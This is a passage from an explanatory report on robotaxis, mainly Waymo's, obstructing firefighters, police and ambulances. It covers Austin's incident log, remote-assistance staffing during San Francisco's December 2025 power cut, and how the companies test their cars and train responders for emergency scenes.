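Holmes also told the committees about a fire in October 2025 where a Waymo entered the scene, backed over a hose line and got stuck when the hose filled with water. He said this compromised firefighters' tactics and safety.

A dry hose lies almost flat on the road, and a car can easily roll over it. Once filled with pressurized water, the hose becomes firm and heavy. The car was sitting on the crew's water supply, but Holmes's account doesn't show whether the hose physically trapped it or the software kept it from driving over an obstacle that had just appeared underneath it.

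The car was reversing and may have been trying to leave. San Francisco's reports mostly describe cars that drove forward onto hoses. If this one was backing out, it was right to leave but took a bad path, much like the car on Nueces five months later.

In Los Angeles, a Waymo made nearly the opposite mistake by driving a passenger through an active police scene at about 3:40 a.m. on November 28, 2025. Police had stopped a stolen vehicle after a chase and were making what they called a high-risk felony arrest when the Waymo drove through the intersection of First Street and Broadway, according to ABC7's *Waymo self-driving taxi takes passenger through active police scene in downtown LA* (2025). In the video described by Police1's *Bystander video shows Waymo obliviously driving through LAPD standoff*, the car turns left at an intersection blocked by several police cruisers with lights and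 sirens on, and passes right by a suspect whom officers are holding at gunpoint.

Waymo said the car had come to a street blocked by police vehicles, turned into an open area that other vehicles were using, and was near the scene for no more than 15 seconds. The police largely supported this account. They did not close the road to traffic until afterward, and they said the car did not affect their tactics, according to El-Bawab, Stone and Looft (2025), *Waymo driverless taxi takes passenger into apparent police standoff*.

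The Los Angeles car may have broken no rule, and human drivers were apparently doing the same thing. Still, many people would have turned the other way on seeing drawn guns, even if the lane was open. The software seems to have based its route on which lanes were clear. In Austin, the risk fell on patients waiting for an ambulance, while in Los Angeles it fell mainly on the passenger, who would have been in the line of fire if the arrest had gone wrong.

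Stopping sooner for flashing lights might have kept the car out of the Los Angeles standoff, but it would not have helped on Nueces Street. In both cities, it would have been better to drive away from the responders by a route they didn't need.

### Austin's incident log

Austin has kept a public log of problems with automated vehicles since July 2023. By the April 2026 meeting, it contained 248 incidents, including crashes, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police. The earlier totals come from Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023), Axios' 2024 report and The Texas Tribune. The last Waymo figure is from Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026).

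| Date | Incidents since July 2023 | Waymo's share |
|---|---|---|
| Early September 2023 | 19 | Small (mostly Cruise) |
| December 10, 2024 | 73 | 19 |
| March 9, 2026 | 230 | 172 since July 2024 |
| Late April 2026 | 248 | Not given |

The city logged about four incidents a month until December 2024 and about ten a month over the next 15 months. Cruise accounted for 53 of the first 73 incidents and then shut down, so nearly all of the growth came from Waymo. Reports involving Waymo rose from about one a month to at least ten.

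Waymo's service also grew in that time. In December 2024, it was just starting to offer rides to selected riders through the Uber app. The city counted more than 100 Waymos in August 2025, and Government Technology put the fleet at 200 in early 2026. The log doesn't include mileage, so it can't show whether each car was causing more or less trouble than before.

The log has other weaknesses, some of which the City of Austin acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicles*. Staff compile it from other departments' reports and calls to the city's 311 line without validating them. It omits reports posted only on social media. Fire and police officials made 31 of the first 73 reports, and residents and other city employees made the rest, so the log mixes ambulance blockages with complaints about taillights shining through a bedroom window. Publicity could also inflate the numbers, although the pace of reports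 barely changed in the weeks after the shooting, when Waymo received heavy news coverage.

Only part of the log concerns first responders. Cars blocked traffic or ignored police in a quarter of the incidents from July 2023 to June 2026, according to an Austin American-Statesman story quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*. At that share, two or three of Waymo's roughly ten reports a month would involve such behavior. For a fleet of 100, that is about one reported incident per car every three years. This estimate is rough, and the true rate is certainly higher because many incidents go unreported.

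The average failure rate is also misleading. On March 1, as many as five cars froze within a few blocks of each other in the same few minutes. A large emergency puts closed roads, crowds and officers directing traffic in one place, so failures that look rare across a year of driving can happen together when they do the most harm.

### Better or worse since 2023

In a July 2026 letter to the companies, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison described "a disturbing trend" in recent months, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). He cited cars that had driven into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones.

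On December 20, 2025, ten weeks before the Austin shooting, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, at least three of them got in the way of emergency crews. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed fire crews called to two fires, one of them the substation fire itself. None of the fire department's 2023 reports describes an ambulance delay nearly that long.

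These cases make it fairly clear that robotaxis now interfere with responders more often in total and in more cities. Waymo's much larger fleet could explain the increase even if each car interferes less often than before.

The best sign of improvement in Austin is how quickly the officer cleared Nueces Street. In 2023, San Francisco crews sometimes waited 20 minutes or more for a company employee. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transportation safety group, told the Tribune that four years earlier police officers had no system for getting in and moving the car. The improvement is in dealing with the failure after it happens, and it relies on an officer to do the work.

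Progress in preventing the failures is less evident. Waymo told California's regulators in August 2023 that it had already changed its software in response to incidents with the fire department. Its cars were still stopping in front of ambulances, driving onto hoses and ignoring officers in 2025 and 2026. A handful of cases can't show how often a car responds correctly, but they show that the problems persisted through several years of software updates.

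Waymo's record with Austin's school buses is another reason for doubt. According to the school district, Waymos illegally passed stopped buses 19 times between August and November 2025. Waymo updated its software in November and issued a recall in December, but the violations continued. In one January case, a remote employee wrongly told the car that it could pass. School buses signal the same way every day, with flashing lights and a fold-out stop sign. Because an officer's flashlight signals at a crowded intersection are much less consistent, there is little reason to expect Waymo to fix its response to them any faster.

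Austin already has most of what it would need to measure the trend properly. Each alert from its dispatch system records the time and place of one major emergency. If Waymo matched those alerts against its cars' recorded positions, it could report how long each exclusion zone took to appear, how many cars entered the 1,000-foot circle and how many stopped there. Ambulance location records could show how long each ambulance waited. Counting per alert would also account for fleet growth, as long as Waymo reported how many of its cars were nearby each time. Dispatchers could use traffic cameras to count human drivers the same way at a sample of scenes, which would provide the comparison that San Francisco's reports lacked. The city can't order any of this under state law, so for now the measurement depends on Waymo agreeing to publish the numbers.

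## Moving a stopped robotaxi out of the way

A stopped robotaxi usually gets going again on its own or with advice from the company's remote assistance staff. If that fails, a specialist team at the company can talk to the responders, or the company can send a crew. As a last resort, a responder can switch off the automated driving and take the wheel, as a police officer had to do with the Waymo on Nueces Street in Austin. Each of these methods takes time, and several failed at once in San Francisco one evening in December 2025.

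### From a request for help to a person at the wheel

When a Waymo's software is unsure how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), agents answer these requests and do not continuously watch any vehicle. So if a car blocks an ambulance without detecting a problem, it may not send a request, and nobody at the company would know to step in until a responder called. On an older help page, Waymo told riders that it monitors all its active cars, but this may refer to automatic alerts.

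In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. His office published the replies, the first of which is *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless truck company. Waymo wrote that its system sends each request to an agent certified for that type of question. The agent might check whether a passenger has left the car or suggest a path around an obstacle. An answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most requests before the agent replies.

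The car then checks the advice against what its sensors show and can reject it. This protects people near the car, but it also means that an agent who understands the problem may be unable to fix it. Patrick Rabbitt, the San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations, said that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This happened to Truck 11's crew on Roanoke Street in 2023.

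Harder cases go to Waymo's Event Response Team, a group of senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions, talk to police and arrange towing. Responders can call a dedicated hotline or scan the code on the car to contact the company. A dispatcher in San Francisco once spent 53 minutes on hold with the hotline.

Waymo can also send a roadside crew, but the crew has to drive to the car, possibly through the traffic jam the car is causing. Waymo promised on its help page that a crew would reach a stranded rider "within a few minutes". San Francisco firefighters recorded a 25-minute response at the Legion of Honor in 2023.

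A responder already at the scene can move the vehicle much faster. The Austin officer drove off about a minute and a half after scanning the code. But he was in contact with Waymo throughout, so even this method can depend on someone at the company answering.

About 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in early 2026 for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Half worked in Arizona or Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines, Axios reported in March. The ratio is hard to judge without knowing how often the cars need an answer. All seven companies refused to give Senator Edward J. Markey that figure, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo called it a trade secret. On March 31, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations.

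### Why companies prefer advice to remote driving

Waymo has a live view of a stuck car but doesn't drive it away remotely. Its main reason is latency, the delay in sending data between the car and the remote agent. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A remote driver would face this delay twice, first in seeing the road and again when their steering commands travel to the car. At 25 mph, a car travels 11 feet during a 300-millisecond round trip and 18 feet during a 500-millisecond one, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

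Advice can arrive half a second late without causing a crash, because the onboard software still detects pedestrians and can brake for them. A dropped connection is also less serious for a car that relies on advice, because it can still look for a place to pull over, while a remotely driven car would have no driver. Interiano also cited security, saying that if Aurora's own staff cannot control a truck's steering and brakes from a distance, an outside attacker can't either.

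The latency argument is much weaker for a car that only needs to move 20 feet to let an ambulance through. At 2 mph, it would travel less than a foot in 300 milliseconds. Waymo has built a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at that speed. But the company reserves the tool for getting a car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road, and said in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training.

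Tesla, which runs a robotaxi service in Austin, gives its remote staff more control. It told Markey that they can take over as a last resort once a car is stopped or moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla said this reduces the need to wait for a first responder or field crew, but it gave no figures on how often it works.

A tool for driving robotaxis remotely at low speed on city streets seems worth trying when a stopped car is blocking an otherwise clear road. Using it inside a fire scene would be riskier, because the operator might not see a hose under the bumper or a firefighter kneeling beside the car.

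Remote advice has risks too. The companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions, but his office pointed to the Waymo that followed a remote agent's wrong advice about a school bus. The software can evidently err by accepting bad advice or by refusing advice that would have cleared the road.

### The San Francisco power cut

The power cut of December 20, 2025, strained this system far more than one car in front of an ambulance does. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to cross, and waited for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo said it had introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

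According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulators, some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for about five hours. Around 5 p.m., the cars' requests for help began to far exceed the normal volume. Answers slowed, and cars waited at intersections without working signals. Waymo did not explain why requests jumped then, but it was about sunset, which may have made the intersections harder for the software to interpret.

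Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire truck from reaching an active fire on Grant Avenue, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m., nearly an hour after the surge began. The mayor kept sending the locations of stuck cars for about three hours.

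Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. He called the breakdown an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the driving software. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, which is consistent with his view. But Waymo had chosen to make the software depend on a human's answer, so the cars' design also contributed.

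Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. SFCTA and KQED both described these as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymos drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo said some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure would include a car that blocked an intersection for 20 minutes before leaving. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted, and at a city hearing on March 2, 2026, its representatives declined to say how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, about 63. Waymo's crews and tow trucks moved nearly all of them, and first responders moved two.

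Those two cars were a small part of what responders dealt with. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency management department, said her dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One dispatcher waited 53 minutes to reach a person. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports Rabbitt's testimony about a Waymo that had entered an area the city had marked as one to avoid and was encroaching on a fire scene, so a firefighter had to deal with it.

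In January, Waymo told the regulators that stalled cars had obstructed responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). In its later filing, Waymo mentioned only the two cars that responders had moved and said it could not speculate about what else responders had experienced. A count of moved cars is a poor measure of obstruction because it excludes cases in which an ambulance crew waits behind a Waymo until the car drives off, however long that takes.

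At the hearing, Waymo said the surge in remote assistance requests that left cars stalled had also caused the long hold times on the hotline. Responders therefore had more trouble reporting a stalled car when many cars were stalled. This is a serious weakness in a line meant for emergencies, and it could be fixed by assigning staff to answer only the hotline.

Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggested another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith had noticed that companies in the industry often lack good systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Robotaxis were also blocking one another, so answering requests in the order they arrived could mean giving permission to a car that had no room to move. Someone would first have to find and free the car at the front.

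Smith also questioned whether a car that waits in a traffic lane for advice counts as Level 4. He argued that a car that pauses where a human driver would not may belong in Level 3, the category for systems that still need a person to take over on request. He wants SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition.

### Why 70 agents were not enough

A short calculation shows how staffing that works on an ordinary day can fail so quickly. Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars need an answer or how long each one takes, so these inputs are assumptions:

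- All 3,000 cars are driving, and each normally needs one answer an hour.
- An agent spends one minute on each request.
- In the power cut, 300 cars are in the dark area at once, and each needs an answer after every five minutes of driving.

On an ordinary day, the fleet sends 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of the 70 agents busy. Requests come at random and sometimes exceed 50 a minute, but the 20 spare agents can nearly always handle the extra ones. The chance that a car has to wait is about half a percent, according to Erlang C, a standard queueing formula.

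When the lights go out, the 2,700 cars elsewhere still occupy 45 agents, which leaves 25 for San Francisco. The 300 cars there at first send 60 requests a minute, but 25 agents can answer only 25. The queue initially grows by 35 cars a minute, then slows because waiting cars don't send new requests. It levels off when 175 cars are stopped and the other 125 are sending 25 requests a minute. Each car then waits 175 ÷ 25, or seven minutes, for an answer.

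Only a tenth of the fleet needed help, and the total workload roughly doubled, from enough work for 50 agents to enough for 105, but the typical wait rose from almost nothing to seven minutes. The ratio of agents to cars is adequate only if the cars need help at different times.

Over the 55 minutes before Waymo suspended service, this would produce nearly 1,400 long stops. That is close to the 1,593 that Waymo logged over eleven hours, but the match is weak evidence because the inputs are so rough. The calculation also assumes that Waymo reserves enough agents for other cities. If requests from all cities joined one queue, the wait in San Francisco would fall to about five and a half minutes, but a car that needed help in Phoenix would wait just as long.

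Doubling the staff to 140 would remove the queue, but it would mean paying dozens of people to sit idle on most days. Reducing how often the cars need an answer is cheaper. If each car in the dark area needed one every 15 minutes instead of every five, the original 25 agents could keep up.

Waymo has mostly taken that approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so cars there no longer need to request confirmation at each dark signal, and it gets an automatic alert when these requests spike. Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response program, told the supervisors that Waymo had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but he couldn't say how many people it had added. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary.

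These changes should prevent a repeat of the event. An earthquake would be harder to handle, because cars could send requests about debris, cracked roads and crowds as well as dark traffic signals, and one message to the fleet would not resolve them all. An earthquake could also cut the phone networks, and adding agents would not help with that.

### A freeway fire and a gas explosion

Sometimes the best available option is for a responder to drive the robotaxi. Just before 5 p.m. on August 30, 2025, a burning car started a grass fire beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, south of San Francisco. The fire jumped the freeway and closed it in both directions. California Highway Patrol officers turned the stranded southbound drivers around and escorted them the wrong way to an exit, according to the local newspaper The Almanac.

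One of the stranded vehicles was a Waymo with a passenger in the back. At first it tried to keep going south. Another driver filmed it moving onto the shoulder and then reversing as the cars ahead turned around. An officer called Waymo, which authorized him to take over. He drove the car the wrong way off the freeway and left it in a park-and-ride lot, and Waymo later had it towed.

Driving software should refuse the officers' instruction to drive the wrong way on a freeway in almost any other situation. If a remote agent had proposed that path, the car might well have rejected it, and it would be worrying if the car accepted such advice easily. A field crew would have had to get through a closed freeway with a fire beside it. The officer was already there and had to get every other driver out, so one more car was a fairly small burden, though it took him away from directing the rest.

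The Dallas gas explosion in 2026 was a less clear case, because DeLatte and Waymo disagree on whether the empty car was blocking crews when the deputy constable drove it away. Even if Waymo is right that the car was about to leave, the deputy's decision was reasonable. A responder can't tell from outside whether a paused car will move in five seconds or is waiting for an agent who won't answer for ten minutes. Nobody was inside to ask, so driving the car was the only way to be sure it would move. A simple outside display showing whether a car is about to move or waiting for help could make some of these interventions unnecessary.

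### Who should do the work

At the March hearing, Carroll said that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" and called this untenable (Landymore, *Emergency Responders Say They’re Now Unpaid “Roadside Assistance” for Confused Waymos*). She said that police had to help with stuck Waymos at at least four intersections during the power cut, by calling the company, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. KQED reported that she also worried that a flood of 911 calls can delay help for people in real danger.

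Waymo replied that responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. A spokesperson said the company did not want this to become the default and would rather the cars left the lane by themselves. Cooper pointed to online training that 1,000 San Francisco responders had taken. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that the company still seemed to expect responders to do the work and was only offering them better training.

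Firefighters in 2023 complained of standing beside cars they could not move, so a quick way to take the wheel was a real improvement. But wanting this for emergencies does not mean they agreed to do it routinely. SFCTA noted that Waymo's representatives accepted that the company relied too much on first responders to remove its cars.

Waymo's own crews carried out nearly all the retrievals on the night of the power cut, which gives the company some support. But the retrieval figures don't include the hours officers spent on hold, guarding stuck cars or working around them. Responders also get calls unrelated to blocked roads. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarizes a CNN investigation, reports that Waymo's staff have requested welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, and that responders sometimes found them drunk and asleep. Waymo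 said it had cut its emergency calls about passengers by more than half.

It remains unclear how much Waymo will spend so that responders rarely have to step in. The fire and emergency management departments asked it to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, but Cooper said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing. Supervisor Myrna Melgar concluded that Waymo's support system was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster, as the queue calculation also suggests.

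Smith described responders in San Francisco and Austin as "effectively subsidizing" automated vehicles. Charging companies for each intervention would make that cost visible and give them a reason to staff their own crews better. It would also require a record of every intervention and how long it took, which neither city has published. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Lurie backed a federal bill that would require a staffed hotline and a minimum standard for how emergency medical workers can move a robotaxi. A common method would spare crews from learning a different one for each company, but it could also make it easier for companies to keep leaving the job to responders.

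## How Waymo and Cruise tested their cars on emergency scenes

Waymo and Cruise both said they tested how their cars handled emergencies before deploying them without a human driver. If so, the robotaxis that later got in responders' way in San Francisco and Austin were running software that had passed those tests. Neither company has published the results, so the public can judge the testing only from the companies' descriptions and one outside review.

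### Recording emergency vehicles in Chandler

In June 2017, Waymo spent a day and part of the night on a closed course with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona. Police cars, motorcycles, ambulances, fire trucks and a few undercover vehicles followed, passed and led Waymo's minivans, whose sensors recorded them at various speeds, distances and angles. According to Waymo's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles*, the company wanted a "library of sights and sounds" to teach its software.

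This testing was mostly data collection. Waymo said the training would let its cars recognize an emergency vehicle they had not encountered before, or one at an unfamiliar angle or in different light, but it gave no detection rates. Including a range of angles was sensible because responders often park diagonally, as they had with the fire truck in the Culver City crash. Waymo also said its new minivans could detect sounds from twice as far away as its earlier cars could. That would roughly double the warning a car gets of an approaching siren, but Waymo did not give either distance.

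The recordings Waymo described all showed emergency vehicles driving near its cars. Such recordings help a car yield to an ambulance, but they are much less useful for teaching it to stay out of a fire scene, keep off a hose or follow an officer's directions.

### What the companies told the CPUC

Six years later, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Assigned Commissioner’s Ruling Setting Status Conference/All Party Meeting to Address Safety Issues* (2023), which called the August 7 meeting, included twelve questions on unexpected stops and training. In the sixth, the commission asked Cruise and Waymo to describe how they tested that their cars "recognize an emergency situation".

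Mathew Wood of Cruise told the CPUC commissioners that the company used simulation, closed-course tests, road tests, data analysis and "regression prevention", according to the transcript. Regression prevention normally means checking that a new version of the software can still do what the old one could. Cruise turned data from its fleet into new tests and ran them in simulation and on a test track before the software went on the road. Wood said these tests ensured that the cars could identify many types of emergency vehicles and personnel and operate safely around them.

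A process like this is good at preventing a known failure from happening again, but a car usually has to encounter the situation first. For example, Wood later said Cruise had made improvements for caution tape and charged hoses that its cars had encountered in the previous year, so some of the test cases had, in effect, come from real emergency scenes in San Francisco.

Shweta Shrivastava, who oversaw driving capabilities at Waymo, described similar testing in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. She said the company specifically assessed how its cars performed around emergency scenes and first responders, and finished its testing before offering driverless rides. Its prediction software drew on many thousands of real encounters with emergency vehicles and many more simulated ones. She referred the commissioners to Waymo's published papers for details.

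In their answers, neither company told the commissioners how many emergency scenes it had tested its cars on, what counted as a pass or how often the cars had passed. It is therefore unclear how many scenes the "extensive testing" covered.

In other testimony that afternoon, Prashanthi Raman of Cruise said the company had learned that police wanted its cars to stop in place, while firefighters sometimes wanted them to get out of the way. This difference would make it hard to define what a car must do to pass a test.

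The cars' reliance on remote staff also complicated testing. A Cruise car contacted a remote advisor every time it detected an emergency vehicle because, as Greg Dieterich acknowledged, people can interpret a fast-changing scene and communicate much faster than the software can. Cruise said these advisors resolved all but 17 of the encounters that its cars could not get through alone in the first half of 2023. But it also blamed about 30 of its 177 retrievals (17 percent) on advisors who had told a car to stop too early. A car whose software passed every simulation could therefore still get stuck in the street. Neither company described testing the car and its remote staff together on an emergency scene.

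David Margines of Waymo said its cars could recognize gestures and blocked streets, and that when one car found a closed road, the information had sometimes reached the rest of the fleet in under a minute. But Jarvis Murray of the Los Angeles transportation department said, without naming the company, that an automated vehicle had failed to respond properly to a traffic officer's hand signals during a very recent power cut.

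Waymo has since explained more about how it decides that its software is ready. In CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the company describes a set of acceptance criteria that guide each approval and feed into its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars are safe enough to operate. Waymo reasonably argues that no single metric can evaluate an automated vehicle's safety. But its description is too general to show whether poor performance at emergency scenes would be enough by itself to hold back a new version.

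### The TÜV SÜD review

In December 2024, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had reviewed its First Responder Program. The program covers Waymo's training, a written guide for responders, procedures for dealing with them, and features of the cars.

Waymo said TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that its cars could recognize instructions from officers and handle active accident scenes. These abilities are closer to what went wrong in San Francisco than anything Waymo described from Chandler. The rest of the review appears to have compared Waymo's procedures with AVSC-I-01-2024, a set of best practices published through SAE. Francesca Favarò, Waymo's head of safety best practices, said the company had spent years "informing industry best practices", so TÜV SÜD was judging Waymo partly by standards the industry had helped write.

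*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported that the review had found that the cars could detect emergency vehicles and respond to traffic officers' hand signals, and that responders could disable them manually. Although the headline describes the result as a pass, Waymo's announcement gives no score, number of runs or description of the scenes. It doesn't specify whether the officers signaled cars to go as well as to stop, whether there was a hose on the road, or whether any of the tests took place at night.

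If a car handled 50 staged scenes in a row without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs in a row, which would be slow and expensive on a closed course with real officers and fire trucks.

Waymo told the CPUC in 2023 that its cars met active emergency vehicles more than 100 times a day. A failure rate of 1 percent would mean about one failure a day. Most of those encounters were probably easier than a staged accident scene, so the actual number of failures should be lower, but a small closed-course test could easily miss a problem that would occur every week in a large fleet.

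The review was still worth doing because an outsider watched the cars respond to officers, which is better evidence than the company's word, and a car that failed such a basic test would clearly not be ready. But TÜV SÜD could check only the software Waymo had at the time. Fifteen months later, responders in Austin spent several minutes trying to wave a line of Waymos through an intersection.

In spring 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management chief, told federal regulators that she was seeing "backsliding" on things that had improved, according to WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. If she is right, regression tests should catch this. Either the tests did not include the situations she had in mind, or the cars passed them in simulation and failed on the street.

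TÜV SÜD later audited how Waymo manages its safety case. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policy documents and interviewed staff to check that the company followed its own policies. Such an audit can show that Waymo collects and reviews its evidence in an orderly way, but it does not test how the cars drive.

### Training the responders

Much of what Waymo and Cruise offered fire and police departments was training for responders. By August 2023, Waymo had trained 2,500 responders in California in a little over two years, including 900 in San Francisco. Its 90-minute class ended with hands-on practice on a car, and it offered a 20-to-30-minute version for officers with less time. Its staff sometimes went to police stations at 5 a.m. to reach officers on a particular shift. Cruise also trained responders in person but had not recorded how many. It made an 18-minute video, then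 cut it to three and a half minutes because responders wanted something shorter.

Darius Luttropp, the fire department's deputy chief, estimated that about a third of its 1,800 members had received some training. He had helped develop the material years earlier and considered that part of the relationship strong, but he complained that the content "doesn't address what we're seeing in the streets".

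Cruise's video showed firefighters cutting a car open to reach a passenger. Luttropp said this reflected his department's early concerns about crashes and high-voltage batteries, the dangers that would remain if the cars could get out of the way as promised. But his crews were not having trouble getting people out of robotaxis. "It's just interference in our fire scene," he said. In the videos, the companies still told responders to contact them by phone, which many firefighters don't carry at a fire.

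Luttropp said it was the cars that were poorly trained, and Murray agreed that the companies had most of the training to do. This seems right for a car that has driven into a fire scene, because even a perfectly trained crew can respond only after the car arrives. Training responders can still shorten the delay, as it may have on Nueces Street, where the officer knew to scan the code on the car.

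Waymo had trained more than 15,000 responders by December 2024, and its *First Responders* page now gives a total of more than 35,000, all trained in person, at over 150 agencies. Waymo has not reported whether trained crews clear its cars faster than untrained ones.

In December 2025, Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents state road safety offices, added a free online course with a quiz and a certificate. According to GHSA (2025), its three modules cover how the cars respond to police and emergency operations, how to approach a car, and how to free passengers or disconnect the battery. *Waymo Is Training First Responders To Interact With Autonomous Vehicles*, by a journalist who took most of the course, reports that it also explains how to recognize a Waymo and how the car should respond to an officer directing traffic.

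The course therefore covers some of what Luttropp found missing, but responders mostly need help when the car doesn't behave as the company told them to expect. In November 2026, UC Berkeley was surveying paramedics, firefighters and police about their experience working around automated vehicles, according to EMS1's *Survey asks EMS, fire and police* (2026). The results may provide better information about these situations.

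### Simulating rare scenes

Simulation can supply the thousands of test runs that a closed course can't. Many driving simulators rebuild scenes from recorded drives, and the images can break down if the simulated car strays far from the original route. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that uses a generative model to produce new scenes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large and varied collection of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data that matches the camera images.

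Engineers can control the model by changing how the car drives, rearranging the road and the other traffic, or describing a change in words. Changing how the car drives could be especially useful for emergency scenes. Waymo says it can replay an event to see whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. Engineers could check this for the robotaxi that stopped halfway through a U-turn on Nueces Street.

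The model can also turn footage from an ordinary camera into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded. In principle, engineers could use a bystander's video or police body camera footage to build a test from a real emergency, even one where no Waymo was present. Waymo's published examples of this feature are scenic drives in Norway, Utah and Death Valley.

Its other examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, a lion and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The closest to an emergency scene are a drive out of a raging fire and a broken-down truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road. None of the published scenes features a firefighter, a hose, caution tape or an officer directing traffic. Waymo presumably chose them to show the model's range, so it may well simulate emergency scenes privately. But Waymo published no results for how its driving software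 performed in any of the scenes, so the announcement is evidence only about the simulator.

Emergency scenes would also be hard to simulate. Waymo says image quality is harder to maintain the longer a simulation runs, though it has a more efficient version of the model for longer scenes. A robotaxi can be stuck at a fire for 20 minutes while crews move hoses and trucks around it. The simulated people would have to react to the car, too. If a real officer would walk over and bang on the hood after getting no response to a wave, but the simulated officer just keeps waving, the test is easier than the real situation.

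Waymo's other recent work is less directly relevant to emergency scenes. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) describes ReD, a simulated driver that Waymo created to help its cars avoid crashes, but most of San Francisco's reports involved no crash.

Presentation slides by Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, give a more relevant example. In them, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, is asked what a driver should do at a crash scene. The model identified responders and an overturned car blocking the streetcar tracks, and its answer was that the driver should slow down and watch for the responders' instructions. The answer is good, and a system that can interpret a scene this well might recognize a closed street that had no cones. But this is a single example, and the model only had to describe the scene without driving through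 it.

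## Why improvised scene layouts are missing from scenario libraries

Waymo and Cruise never published their scenario libraries, so outsiders can't check how often fire hoses appear in them. The libraries that researchers have published show what the field tends to include. They contain ambulances, crashes and roadworks, but rarely the layouts that responders improvise, such as a hose across a lane or an officer waving cars past a red light.

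### How engineers build a library

Engineers fill a library in four main ways, and each tends to leave out emergency scenes.

Developers can build scenarios from crash records by reconstructing the vehicles' positions and speeds and replacing one driver with their own software. Most of the incidents the San Francisco Fire Department reported in 2023 involved no crash, so this method would miss them.

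Engineers can also search driving logs for patterns such as a car changing lanes ahead. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, a 2024 paper, describes an experiment that collected more than 200,000 scenarios this way from highway recordings. All of them belonged to ten categories chosen beforehand, and this kind of search finds only the patterns engineers specify.

The international standard ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022) describes a systematic way for experts to list dangerous situations. Engineers define the range of situations that matter for the vehicle, then look for risk factors, or conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They use these to build critical scenarios, compile them into a catalogue and derive concrete scenarios for testing. The standard's annexes cover critical scenarios related to traffic, perception and vehicle control. An officer's hand signal that overrides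 a traffic light doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.

Finally, engineers can create new scenarios by varying numbers such as speed and distance in an existing one. This can produce a thousand versions of a cut-in, but it can't add a fire hose to a scenario that didn't have one.

ISO 34502 also applies only to limited-access highways, although companies can use its method for city streets, where most of the robotaxi incidents happened.

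### How engineers measure coverage

The paper *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the possible conditions, behaviors and hazards where a system operates. Nobody has a complete list of these, so researchers measure coverage against a list or a set of recordings they have.

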